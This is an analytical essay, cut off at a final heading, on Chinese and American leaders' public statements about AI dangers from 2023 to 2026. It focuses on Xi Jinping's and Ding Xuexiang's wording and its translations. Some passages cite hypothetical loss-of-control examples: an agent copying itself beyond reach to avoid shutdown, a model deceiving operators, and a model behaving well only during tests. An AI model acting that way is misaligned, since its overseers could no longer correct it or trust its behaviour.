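# What Chinese and American leaders have said about the dangers of AI, 2023–2026

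## Who is speaking, in what form, and about which dangers

Since 2023, the leaders of China and the United States, the two countries at the front of artificial intelligence (AI), have repeatedly spoken in public about its dangers. After the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, heads of state soon began discussing questions that had mostly concerned specialists. Their remarks range from party documents drafted over months to quick social media posts. Analysts search these remarks for clues to what the two governments believe and will do, but can misread them by treating a phrase that a committee negotiated as one man's opinion, or by assuming that two leaders who both say "safety" mean the same thing.

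### The speakers

Six politicians account for most of the record. Xi Jinping's power comes from his post as general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party. He is also president of China and chairman of the commission that commands its armed forces. Ding Xuexiang is executive vice-premier, the first deputy to the premier, who runs China's government. He also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of men who lead the party. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025. Kamala Harris was his vice-president and, in 2024, the Democratic candidate to succeed him. Donald Trump, the Republican who defeated her, was president from 2017 to 2021 and returned to office in January 2025. JD Vance, his vice-president since then, was previously a venture capitalist and a senator for Ohio.

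Vance has his own voters and may seek the presidency, whereas Ding owes his rank to the party leadership and used to run the office that serves Xi directly. Ding's public remarks are therefore unlikely to stray far from what Xi would accept.

### Six dangers

The term "AI risk" covers at least six worries. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. For example, engineers might try to switch off a faulty software agent and find that it has copied itself to machines they cannot reach. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, even if the system works as intended, as when a gang has a chatbot write the code to lock a hospital's records for ransom. A military accident is harm that nobody intends, as when a warship's targeting software mistakes an airliner for a missile and the crew, with seconds to decide, fires. Harm to jobs and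 privacy is more ordinary and already familiar to voters. An insurer might, for instance, dismiss its claims clerks and install a program that it trained on customers' medical files.

The other two worries concern the power of states. One is the stability of the regime. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released standards that list 31 main risks of AI services. Violations of the party's "core socialist values" come first, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. A set of sample questions, which one of the bodies behind the standards helped to write, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a matter of "undermining national unity". A chatbot that gave a frank history of Taiwan's elections would therefore count as a safety failure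 in Beijing, though not in Washington. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier Chinese standard and notes that it also names risks that regulators everywhere recognise, including biased algorithms and leaks of personal data.

Governments also fear having too little AI. A country that falls behind could, for example, have a rival's systems find weaknesses in its power grid before its own engineers do. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society judges that China's leaders probably see falling behind as an existential threat, given American controls on the chips that China can buy. Business Today reports that Trump has argued that American leadership in AI is critical to economic and national power.

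The worries overlap in practice. If a hacker's AI agent keeps attacking after he tells it to stop, that is both misuse and loss of control. But it is still useful to separate the fear of falling behind from the rest, because it is a reason to move quickly, while the fear of losing control is a reason to be cautious. A politician who calls AI dangerous may mean either.

### How the words are made

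In Beijing, a leader's published words are usually the work of an institution. The most authoritative text is the report that the general secretary delivers to the party congress every five years. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, it formally belongs to the outgoing Central Committee. The 2017 report took ten months to draft. Xi headed the team and five officials did much of the daily work, according to the South China Morning Post's *5 men, 10 months and 1 long speech*. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a RAND study (Wang, 2025), describes the usual process for such texts. Leaders pick a drafting team and instruct it, the team researches and writes, officials across the party propose changes (several thousand for a congress report), and the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, typically gives approval. The arguments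 take place in internal channels that outsiders cannot read.

Publications also differ in authority. An editorial in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, has the Central Committee's approval, while a senior scholar's signed article in a city paper gives only his own view, however well connected he is. Foreign accounts of "what Beijing thinks" about AI are sometimes based on signed articles of this sort.

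Much of what the public knows of Xi's views on AI comes from Politburo study sessions, where the leaders hear an expert and Xi gives instructions. According to Gore's *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020), a session usually consists of about 80 minutes of lecture, half an hour of discussion and ten minutes of closing remarks by the general secretary. The party's Central Policy Research Office manages the topics and, Gore presumes, vets the lecturers and what they will say. The official news agency Xinhua then publishes a summary that omits the discussion and includes only selected parts of the closing remarks. A full text may appear much later or never, and Xi's remarks to a November 2015 session appeared in August 2020.

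The closing remarks may not be a reaction to the lecture either. Zhao Shukai (2025), who spent nearly forty years writing for Chinese leaders, recalls in *Ghostwriters of Reform* that when he lectured to the Politburo in 2006, he also drafted the speech that the general secretary, Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao, was to give afterwards. He describes the job as finding words that reconcile conflicting views within the leadership. Gore thinks that Xi uses the sessions to push through his own ideas, so Xi may have a larger part in the wording than Hu did, but readers of the Xinhua summary cannot tell how much larger.

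American presidents also have ghostwriters, and many officials review their scripted speeches. *The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024) explains how the official who controls the president's paperwork can also control his speeches. Under George H. W. Bush, the staff secretary's office sent each draft to the White House lawyers and the chief of staff, to the national security adviser if it touched on foreign affairs, and to the budget office if it announced significant policy. The office then had to reconcile their comments, which sometimes flatly contradicted each other. The staff secretary was central to this process under both Bushes but not under Barack Obama.

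Trump's speechwriters work in a similar way. The Washington Examiner's *Ross Worthington* (2026) recounts the 2022 testimony to Congress in which Trump's chief speechwriter described sending drafts round the departments, having two teams independently check contentious facts and working in the president's handwritten changes. He also said that the writers treated Trump's tweets as a guide to what was on his mind, so a phrase from a post can reappear in a formal address. Trump then delivers his speeches largely off the cuff, so a prepared text is weak evidence of what he said.

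Nobody clears an answer to a reporter in advance, though aides may prepare one. Trump answers reporters often, in long Oval Office sessions and in calls from journalists who have his number. These answers show him at his least guarded, but the reporter chose the subject. A president who calls AI dangerous when asked whether it is has not raised the matter himself.

Trump's posts on Truth Social, the platform he created, skip the approvals that a press release would need, the Republican strategist Eric James Wilson told NPR. NPR's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) counted 2,249 posts in the first four months of 2026, just under 19 a day. According to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Mouthpiece Leaps to Defend Trump Over Racist Post*, Trump has said he likes to type his posts himself and sometimes dictates them. IBTimes UK, relaying *The Wall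 Street Journal*, describes an aide who brings him printouts of possible posts and publishes those he signs off. The *Journal*'s sources said that he approves everything. Yet the White House blamed a staff member for a racist video that appeared on the account, and Trump said he had watched only the beginning of it. It seems safe to treat a long post about AI as something he was willing to put his name to, though he may not have chosen each word, and he plainly did not choose the words in the articles and videos he reposts.

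Xi and Ding rarely take unscripted questions from reporters, and neither posts on social media as Trump does. Press answers, frank interviews and posts, which are half of the forms American leaders use, therefore barely exist on the Chinese side. This is partly why Xi's record looks more consistent than Trump's.

Both governments issue readouts, which are summaries of a meeting or call. Each side writes its own without needing the other's consent, so a topic may fill a paragraph in one and be missing from the other. A joint statement is a stronger document because both sides had to accept the wording.

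Trump's exact words have been harder to check since May 2025, when the White House replaced the transcripts of his remarks on its website with videos, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump transcripts removed from White House website*. Staff still transcribe the remarks privately. Presidents of both parties had published transcripts for decades, according to Time's *As Trump’s White House Purges Public Records*. A government compilation still publishes official texts about six weeks after the event, according to the American Presidency Project's page for Trump's *Remarks at The People's House Exhibit and an Exchange with Reporters* (2025), so readers who want to check more recent remarks have to use the video. Xi's approved texts are easy to find, but the public does not see the occasions themselves.

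### Set phrases and the word anquan

Chinese Communist Party texts rely on set phrases called *tifa* (提法). The party uses them deliberately and "never profligately", the journalist Qian Gang wrote in China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012). After the leaders agree on a phrase in private, they publish it, and lower-ranking officials show loyalty by repeating it word for word. An official who stays silent or uses a different phrase may be resisting the policy behind it.

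Wang gives four signs of a set phrase: it states a political judgement that party media repeat verbatim, its authority comes from a party leader or institution, it appears in documents sent to party bodies, and it often claims to resolve a tension between two goals. Small changes in wording can announce large decisions. In 2013 the party changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", telling officials to interfere less. A phrase more relevant to AI calls for an integrated approach to "development and security". Wang says party leaders resisted it before they endorsed it. Chinese statements on AI usually take the same form, promising both progress and *anquan*.

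Counting words is a poor substitute for this kind of reading. Many foreign analysts noticed that *anquan* appeared 91 times in the 2022 party congress report, up from 54 in 2017, and some concluded that security had gained on other priorities. Wang objects that repetition within a single document is weak evidence. The useful evidence is where a phrase came from, where it appears in major documents and how widely officials adopt it.

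*Anquan* (安全) is also hard to translate, because it covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against enemies. The title of one draft standard contains the word twice, and CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, renders it once as "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, chose "security" in *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), although the text goes back to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which most English readers would consider a matter of safety. In 2018 and 2025, Xi asked for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. DigiChina translated the word as "secure" in 2018, and its editor now notes that "safe" would also work.

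Western specialists disagree about how much the ambiguity of *anquan* hides. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees Chinese institutions starting to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, and cites the launch in February 2025 of a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks talk of convergence is premature. He argues that the Chinese firms that signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024 understood the word much as the regulator does, with political control first, and points out that 10 of the 17 signatories had helped write the regulator's standards. His evidence is good on what companies must do before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, but weaker on what Xi has in mind, since a state can censor chatbots and also worry about losing control of them. When a Chinese leader uses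 *anquan* alone, the best translation is often "safety or security", and only the surrounding sentences can narrow it down.

### Four questions for every speaker

Remarks that differ this much in form become comparable only if a reader puts the same questions to each. (Whether the speaker meant them is a separate matter, for which signalling theory looks at what a statement costs the person who makes it.)

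Speakers often name no specific danger. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, observe in the DigiChina collection that the published account of Xi's 2025 remarks lists remedies, such as monitoring and emergency response, but identifies no technology or scenario. Familiar phrases can also be ambiguous. Both governments speak of "human control", which may refer to the launch of nuclear weapons, military decisions in general or AI as a whole.

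Speakers differ on whom AI threatens. They may describe a faked video as an injury to the person it shows, an attack on an election or a challenge to the Communist Party's authority. Those who warn of a danger to "humanity" are making a different claim from those who warn of a danger to "our workers" or "our country".

Speakers propose different remedies, including laws, treaties, promises from companies and larger research budgets. A speaker who describes a grave danger from AI and then proposes to build it faster shows that he worries more about falling behind.

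Around his meeting with Xi in September 2026, Trump signalled that he did not want to slow the development of superintelligence, Business Today reports. (In technical writing the word means AI far beyond human ability, but since that month his administration has used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) Xi said that the two countries share a responsibility to keep AI under human control and that their rivalry should stay within limits. Both positions also suit the leaders' interests. Trump has little reason to welcome limits because he believes his country is ahead, while Xi has a good deal to gain from them because Chinese companies cannot buy the best American chips.

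## Xi Jinping: keep AI under human control, and do not fall behind

In almost all his statements on AI, Xi Jinping says that China must not fall behind in the technology and that people must keep control of it. He talks mostly about not falling behind, and that message has hardly changed since 2023. Human control has grown from a clause in a meeting summary to a theme of his July 2026 speech in Shanghai. Even there, he did not say who should hold that control or what losing it would look like.

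### The first statements, 2023–2024

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo met under Xi to review the economy. The official summary contains one sentence on AI, an instruction to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risks. The Chinese term for general AI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people at most mental tasks, or general-purpose software such as a chatbot. Because the term is ambiguous and the leaders named no specific risk, the sentence shows little more than that they thought the new systems mattered.

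Xi took the subject to an international audience in October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing summit for partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Its principles for all governments include keeping AI under human control at all times and building systems that people can audit and trace. It also objects to countries using technological monopolies and sanctions to hold back AI elsewhere. Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China the day before the announcement. In July 2026, Xi was still pairing the call for human control with the complaint about American policy.

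In July 2024, at its Third Plenum, the party's Central Committee adopted a long decision on reform, drafted by a group that Xi led. The decision mentions AI in three places. It lists AI among the strategic industries that officials should support. A passage on the internet and public opinion calls for better management of generative AI. A passage on public safety, near measures on food, medicines and biological hazards, orders a system of AI *anquan* oversight. An accompanying question-and-answer guide for party members warns against unrestrained growth at the expense of safety. An official could cite the public-safety passage to justify preparing for accidents, or the internet passage to justify preparing to censor.

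### What Xi told the Politburo in April 2025

The fullest official account of Xi's views before 2026 comes from the Politburo study session of 25 April 2025, where Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on AI. The Politburo had first studied AI in 2018, and no other science and technology topic had received a second session, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025). Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, attributed the attention to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had impressed foreign engineers that winter.

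CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* includes the official Chinese summary of Xi's speech and an English translation. Four of the six paragraphs on the speech are about development, and they contain a little over 70% of the Chinese characters. One paragraph, about an eighth of the text, is about risk, and the last is about international cooperation.

Xi began the part on development by admitting that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies, and said it must face the gap and redouble its efforts. To take the lead, he said, China needed breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, and should concentrate on high-end chips and the basic software that other programs run on. He then listed China's advantages, including its plentiful data and huge market, and asked companies to lead universities and research institutes in turning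 research into products. He wanted officials to help through tax policy, government purchasing and intellectual property rules, and schools at every level to teach AI.

In the two-sentence paragraph on risk, Xi first says that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities. He then tells officials to hurry to write laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines, and to build systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable. Governments build such systems for epidemics and floods, which they expect but cannot date, so his request goes further than a general appeal for ethical AI. But he names no emergency, as Wagner and Zhou observed. His words would fit a mass leak of medical records, a wave of faked videos before a party congress or a software agent that evades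 its operators.

Foreign readers mostly know this text from three English versions, which differ at several points: the CSIS translation, Xinhua's own *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), and CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

| Chinese wording | CSET's translation of Xinhua | CSIS | Xinhua's own English |
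|---|---|---|---|
| 短板弱项 (China's weak spots in theory and core technology) | sentence missing | "shortcomings and weaknesses" | "gaps and deficiencies" |
| 自主可控 (of chips and software) | "autonomously controllable" | "autonomous, controllable" | "independent, controllable" |
| 前所未遇 (of risks; literally "never before encountered") | "unprecedented" | "unprecedented" | "unprecedented" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 (of AI itself) | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | "safe, reliable and controllable" |
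| 具有广泛共识 (of global rules; "having broad consensus") | missing | "globally recognized" | "with extensive consensus" |

CSET's translation omits Xi's sentence on China's weaknesses, which is the most important difference between the translations. Without it, Xi asks the party to face "disparities" that he has not mentioned, and readers lose the clearest evidence that he worries about falling behind. All three translators use "unprecedented" for both opportunities and risks, but in Chinese Xi spoke of opportunities that nobody has had before and risks that nobody has met before. He may have asked officials to hurry because they have no experience of such risks.

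### Proposals abroad and warnings at home

On 1 November 2025 Xi addressed the leaders of the 21 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) economies in Gyeongju, South Korea. In *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (2025), he repeated his April call for AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair". He also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), where countries would coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Beijing had proposed the organization earlier that year, but Xi had not spoken of it before, according to the Greek news report *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο» στην ισχύ των* (Liberal.gr). Trump had met Xi and flown home before the summit, so Xi could present China as the alternative to an American government that rejected such regulation. The problem Xi described was inequality, both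 a widening development gap and a "digital and AI divide", and the organization he proposed would do more to spread AI than to restrain it.

Xi's remarks in January 2026 were also mostly about ambition. On 20 January he told ministers at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, that AI was an "epoch-making" change and compared it to the industrial revolution. *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), a trade bulletin from OODA Loop, relays this account from the *South China Morning Post*. Ten days later the Politburo held a study session on "future industries". In the summary, which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* prints in Chinese and English, Xi wants regulators to leave companies room while managing them well, and to "guard against related risks".

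Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin research centre, makes a stronger claim about that session. She writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from July 2026, that Xi sounded the alarm about loss of control in a discussion of future technologies. The published summary does not contain the phrase "loss of control", so it cannot support her claim on its own, though she may have drawn on a fuller text.

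Xi used sharper language about AI on 8 July 2026, in a speech to China's leading scientists in Beijing. Most of what the official media reported was familiar. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) presented the speech as a call to speed up innovation. According to People's Daily Online's *Scientists vow quicker path to applications* (2026), he told universities and research institutes to work closely with companies. But he also said that the advance of AI and other frontier technologies was accelerating and that their "double-edged sword" effect was "increasingly evident". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Xi's wording supports that description. In April 2025 he had spoken of risks that AI brings, and now he spoke of effects that were already visible,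 though again he named none.

A week later the party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay interpreting Xi's sentence. Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans"), discusses how people lose themselves to machines and quotes the sentence at the end. Wen Ping is a pen name that the journal uses for commentary, so the essay carries more weight than a scholar's opinion and less than a speech by Xi. Wen worries that people will defer to algorithms instead of judging for themselves, that workers will become appendages of data labelling, and that AI will distribute information and opportunities by a logic the public cannot question. Wen attributes the danger to people who believe that algorithms should run business and institutions, and blames that belief on Western "instrumental rationalism". The essay does not discuss machines that escape or disobey. Wen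 answers instrumental rationalism with Marx, for whom machines extend human labour and should not dominate people, and Confucius, who held that a gentleman is not a vessel with a single use. Wen proposes laws, ethics reviews, duties for companies and better public understanding of AI.

### The Shanghai speech

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person, according to Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026). *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists heads of state and leaders of international organisations among the guests. Two months earlier in Beijing, Xi and Trump had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Unlike Xi's study-session remarks, the Shanghai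 speech was published in full, in Chinese and English.

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", then made four points, on innovation, risk, culture and global governance. On risk, he asked all governments for the same laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response he had asked of Chinese officials in April 2025. He added that governments should prevent abuse and malicious use, take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end he called for constantly improving the measures that "forestall loss of control".

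The Chinese word for "inherent", *neisheng* (内生), means "arising from within", and the word for "secondary", *yansheng* (衍生), means "derived". A model that deceives its operators would be an inherent risk, and unemployment caused by firms adopting it would be a secondary one. Arcesati thinks the distinction may show concern about flaws in the design of the models. She also says the reference to loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. But she is not convinced that China's leaders share international safety researchers' worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intended.

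The official English translations change the balance Xi strikes between development and safety. In Chinese, he says that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety or security). In the English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", with no mention that development ranks equally. Elsewhere the English weakens his warning. On loss of control, Xi says in Chinese that the faster the technology moves, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards. The translators replaced this comparison with a remark that AI is moving at "staggering speed".

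Neither version contains a request to slow down. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He also encouraged open source, which lets anyone download and alter a published model. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, in the same DigiChina forum, finds that commitment notable because releasing models this way becomes more dangerous as they grow more powerful. She expects stricter testing before release, but thinks Xi is unwilling to give up the chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. If Xi's main fear were loss of control, he would probably have said more about models that their makers cannot recall.

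Xi addressed much of the speech to poorer countries. He celebrated the founding of WAICO, based in Shanghai, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. He warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that Washington officials will dismiss such lines but are not their audience, since most countries have no leading AI company. She also doubts that Beijing would extend its respect for other cultures to Taiwan, which is building its own language model partly to avoid Chinese data.

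### Silence in Shenzhen

Four months later China hosted APEC in Shenzhen. On 18 November 2026 Xi told business leaders, in *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026), that cooperation on AI would drive growth, and he presented China as a testing ground for robots and self-driving cars. The next day, speaking to the heads of government in *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter of the Asia-Pacific* (2026), he called AI and the digital economy engines of growth and encouraged "the broad application of AI". He did not mention its risks or human control, or repeat the phrase "beneficial, safe and fair" that he had used in Gyeongju.

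The occasion explains part of this, because APEC is an economic forum and Xi was courting investors. But people were pressing the big powers to do more about AI's dangers, and that same week the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين تدعو لتعزيز التعاون الدولي في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Xi had a reason to raise the dangers but preferred to talk about growth. He did not take back what he said in Shanghai, but his silence suggests that he raises the dangers with some audiences and not others.

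### Controllable by whom?

One of two explanations that fit Xi's record is that he fears AI that nobody can control. He has used the phrase "under human control" in his international message since 2023, and it refers to control by humanity, not by China or the party. In April 2025 he asked for an emergency response system, which would make little sense if he expected only bad content and bias. In July 2026 he distinguished risks that arise inside the technology from other risks, and used the ordinary Chinese word for a machine out of control. His warnings became more specific over three years, and he chose to publish the full text of the speech that contained the most specific one.

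Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, links the timing to the progress of Chinese AI. While Chinese models lagged, she writes in the DigiChina forum, decision makers saw the safety of the most capable models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, it is their concern too. The party also has its own motive for taking the danger seriously, because a government that tolerates no rival centre of power would have much to fear from a capable system that nobody can control.

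The other explanation is that "controllable" chiefly means controllable by the party and by China. The strongest evidence is in the April 2025 summary, which contains the word *kekong* (可控), "controllable", twice. It first appears in *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which Xi applies to chips and software, and there it means that no foreign government can cut off the supply. Three paragraphs later he wants AI itself to be safe, reliable and *kekong*. Arcesati notes that in Chinese AI policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and a Politburo member who had just heard it applied to chips could easily have understood it in all three senses.

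Xi told the Politburo to keep a firm grip on the initiative in AI governance as well as in AI development, so he sees rule-making as something countries compete over. The Third Plenum listed its order on generative AI among measures to manage public opinion. In Shanghai, right after asking for human control, Xi criticized countries that "overstretch" national security in AI, which is how Beijing usually describes American restrictions on chips. Even Wen, though concerned with human judgment, concludes that platforms and developers need more supervision.

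The word "controllable" is ambiguous on its own, but the surrounding words narrow its meaning. When Xi means independence from foreign suppliers he adds *zizhu*, "autonomous", and his sentences on risk do not contain it. No one would describe a shortage of American chips as a loss of control over AI, either. It is harder to rule out that Xi means political control, because Chinese speakers use *shikong*, "out of control", for a crowd or an online rumour as readily as for a machine, and Xi did not specify who might lose control of what. The party also claims to act for the people, so "human control" of AI in China would in practice mean control by its officials.

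The two explanations are compatible, since a man who worries about losing control of society has good reason to worry about losing control of a machine. But if Xi mainly fears runaway systems, we would expect China to put much more effort into technical safety research, whereas if he mainly wants obedient ones, we would expect regulators to tighten control over companies. Arcesati proposes watching for this difference. Judging by the texts alone, evidence that Xi wants political and national control runs from 2023 to 2026, while explicit evidence that he fears AI's own behaviour is recent and consists of a few phrases.

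### Xi's answers to the four questions

Xi is most specific about the danger of falling behind. He names the weak points, from chips to basic theory, and gives officials a list of ways to fix them. He mentions misuse in general terms, and loss of control without describing a case of it. He does not name job losses or military accidents as risks in the April 2025 summary or the Shanghai speech.

At home, Xi describes AI as a matter of China's strength and says the party leadership must act. Abroad, he describes it as a threat to humanity as a whole, with special attention to poorer countries that might miss the benefits. He does not say in either setting that AI threatens the party's rule, although the 2024 decision treats AI partly as a matter of managing public opinion.

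Xi's response to these dangers is to regulate AI and also develop more of it. In China, he wants to speed up work on laws, monitoring and emergency plans, and to spend more on research. Internationally, he wants countries to adopt common standards, give the United Nations a larger role and join WAICO. He has not asked for a pause or for a limit on how capable AI systems may become, even in the Shanghai speech.

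China stands to gain relief from its shortage of American chips, and shared rules would also give it influence over a technology in which the United States leads. Lu adds that Chinese leaders gain credibility abroad by showing that they share international concerns about safety, and she leaves open whether the change in tone is strategic or opportunistic. The organisation in Shanghai may bring Xi less influence than he hopes. Schaefer says China's earlier attempts to found bodies for governing technology have not been particularly successful. Schaefer finds this offer more attractive than most but wants a broader range of countries to join.

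## Ding Xuexiang's remark about brakes, and other senior Chinese officials

Xi has mostly spoken of AI's risks in general terms, so foreign analysts who want a vivid quotation from Beijing often quote Ding Xuexiang. At Davos in January 2025, Ding compared AI to a car on a fast road, whose driver needs good brakes before he dares to accelerate. The comparison supports speed as much as caution, and in the same answer Ding described rivalry between countries more sharply than any other danger.

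### An answer, not part of the speech

Ding gave a formal address at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. In the official text, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), he presented AI as both an opportunity and a source of inequality. He listed it with quantum technology and biomedicine among the fields that were flourishing, and complained that the gap in AI between rich and poor countries was still widening. The text does not mention brakes or any danger from the technology itself. The Forum's own transcript, *Davos 2025*, ends with the same closing thanks and does not contain the remark about brakes either.

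Ding made the remark afterwards, in reply to questions from Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025). The official English account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), gives the question as how AI and other innovations could better serve humanity. Schwab therefore chose the subject but asked about benefits, and Ding brought up the risks himself. He had probably prepared to do so, since his answer includes the party's standard pairing of development and security and the number of countries and regions, more than 160, with which China cooperates on science.

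Trump had taken office the day before and had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Hours after Ding spoke, Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. DeepSeek had released its R1 model on inauguration day, though few people outside the industry had noticed yet. Bela, Chen and colleagues note in *Ding warns Davos AI can be ‘Ali Baba’s cave’ or Pandora’s box* that Ding was the first senior Chinese leader to address foreign concerns about China's economy and foreign policy since Trump's second term began. Without naming the United States, Ding spoke in the address of "imminent tariff wars and trade wars", and Cao and Xing (2025) report in *Global unity stressed at Davos* that he warned a divided world would face "unimaginable" consequences.

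### The whole answer, in three versions

Ding began by saying that AI brings revolutionary change, and that China shares its technology with poorer countries so that innovation does not become a game for the rich. He then said that AI could also become a source of risks, and made the comparison with the car. He said China was developing AI mainly to modernise its economy and improve its people's lives, and would neither follow others blindly nor compete excessively. He added that China had robust regulation in place and was confident that it could manage the technology.

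At the end of his answer, Ding said that disorderly competition between countries over AI would result in a "gray rhino", a common term for an obvious danger that people ignore. He credited the United Nations with managing nuclear safety and biosecurity effectively for decades, and wanted it to have the central role in making strong rules for AI, with all countries taking part. AI would then, he said, become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than "Pandora's box".

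In addition to the consulate's English version, the state newspaper China Daily reported the answer in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025), and the newsletter Geopolitechs published an independent translation.

| Part of the answer | Official English | China Daily | Geopolitechs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes | "he is not sure the brake is functional" | "we don't have control over the brakes system" | "the braking system is not well controlled" |
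| The accelerator | "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" | "we can't confidently press the accelerator" | "we cannot confidently step on the accelerator" |
| The balance | "development and security" | "safety with progress" | "development and security" |
| Limits on innovation | "keep innovation from going astray" | missing | the "right degree" of innovation |
| China's own conduct | no "excessive international competition" | no "excessive competition" | no "unrestrained international competition" |

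All three translations say that a driver without dependable brakes cannot speed up with confidence. In the official version the driver doubts whether the brakes work, while in the other two he lacks control of them. The Chinese probably included a word for control, because a fourth translation, in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, also has one. But the word refers to control of the brakes, so the remark is weak evidence that Ding was thinking of AI escaping its makers' control.

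Other differences affect the meaning more. Cao has "safety" where the official translators have "security", because *anquan* can mean either. Keeping innovation from "going astray" means correcting its direction, whereas the "right degree" of innovation suggests that there can be too much of it. The official English loses this more cautious idea. Cao's article also opens with a Pandora's box "of uncontrollable risks". The words "of uncontrollable risks" are outside the article's quotation marks and absent from the other two versions, so the reporter probably added them. Attributing them to Ding would turn his remark into a warning about loss of control.

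None of the three is a word-for-word record. The consulate mostly reports Ding's speech indirectly, and although Geopolitechs labels its text a transcript, phrases such as "He stressed that" suggest that it translates an official summary. C-SPAN's recording of the session is a better check. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI, quotes from the recording. In that quotation, Ding warns against allowing "this reckless competition among countries to continue", which suggests that it has already begun. The official English says "descend into", which suggests that it has not.

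### Why a driver wants brakes

A driver can safely go fast only if his car has good brakes. The argument is that rules and safeguards likewise let people use AI sooner and more widely. A hospital, for example, will let software read its scans sooner if the staff can switch it off and go back to having radiologists read them.

Ding's remark therefore implies that AI safety and development are compatible. It gives Chinese regulators a reason to test models before release, and Chinese companies a reason to expect permission once their models pass. Ding also told his audience that China already had robust regulation. If so, by his reasoning, China can speed up AI development.

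The metaphor does imply a commitment to caution, since a driver whose brakes had failed would have to slow down. Ding did not describe what failure would look like or who would decide that it had happened. If a model learned to behave well only during tests, engineers would not discover that its safeguards had failed until they were needed.

Ding's comparison also involves only one car, but a reckless driver can still hit a careful one. That may be why he moved from China's own regulation to rules for all countries. The gray rhino in his answer was disorderly competition, not AI itself. Common rules would also have bound the United States, whose new president disliked regulating AI.

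### Who quotes which half

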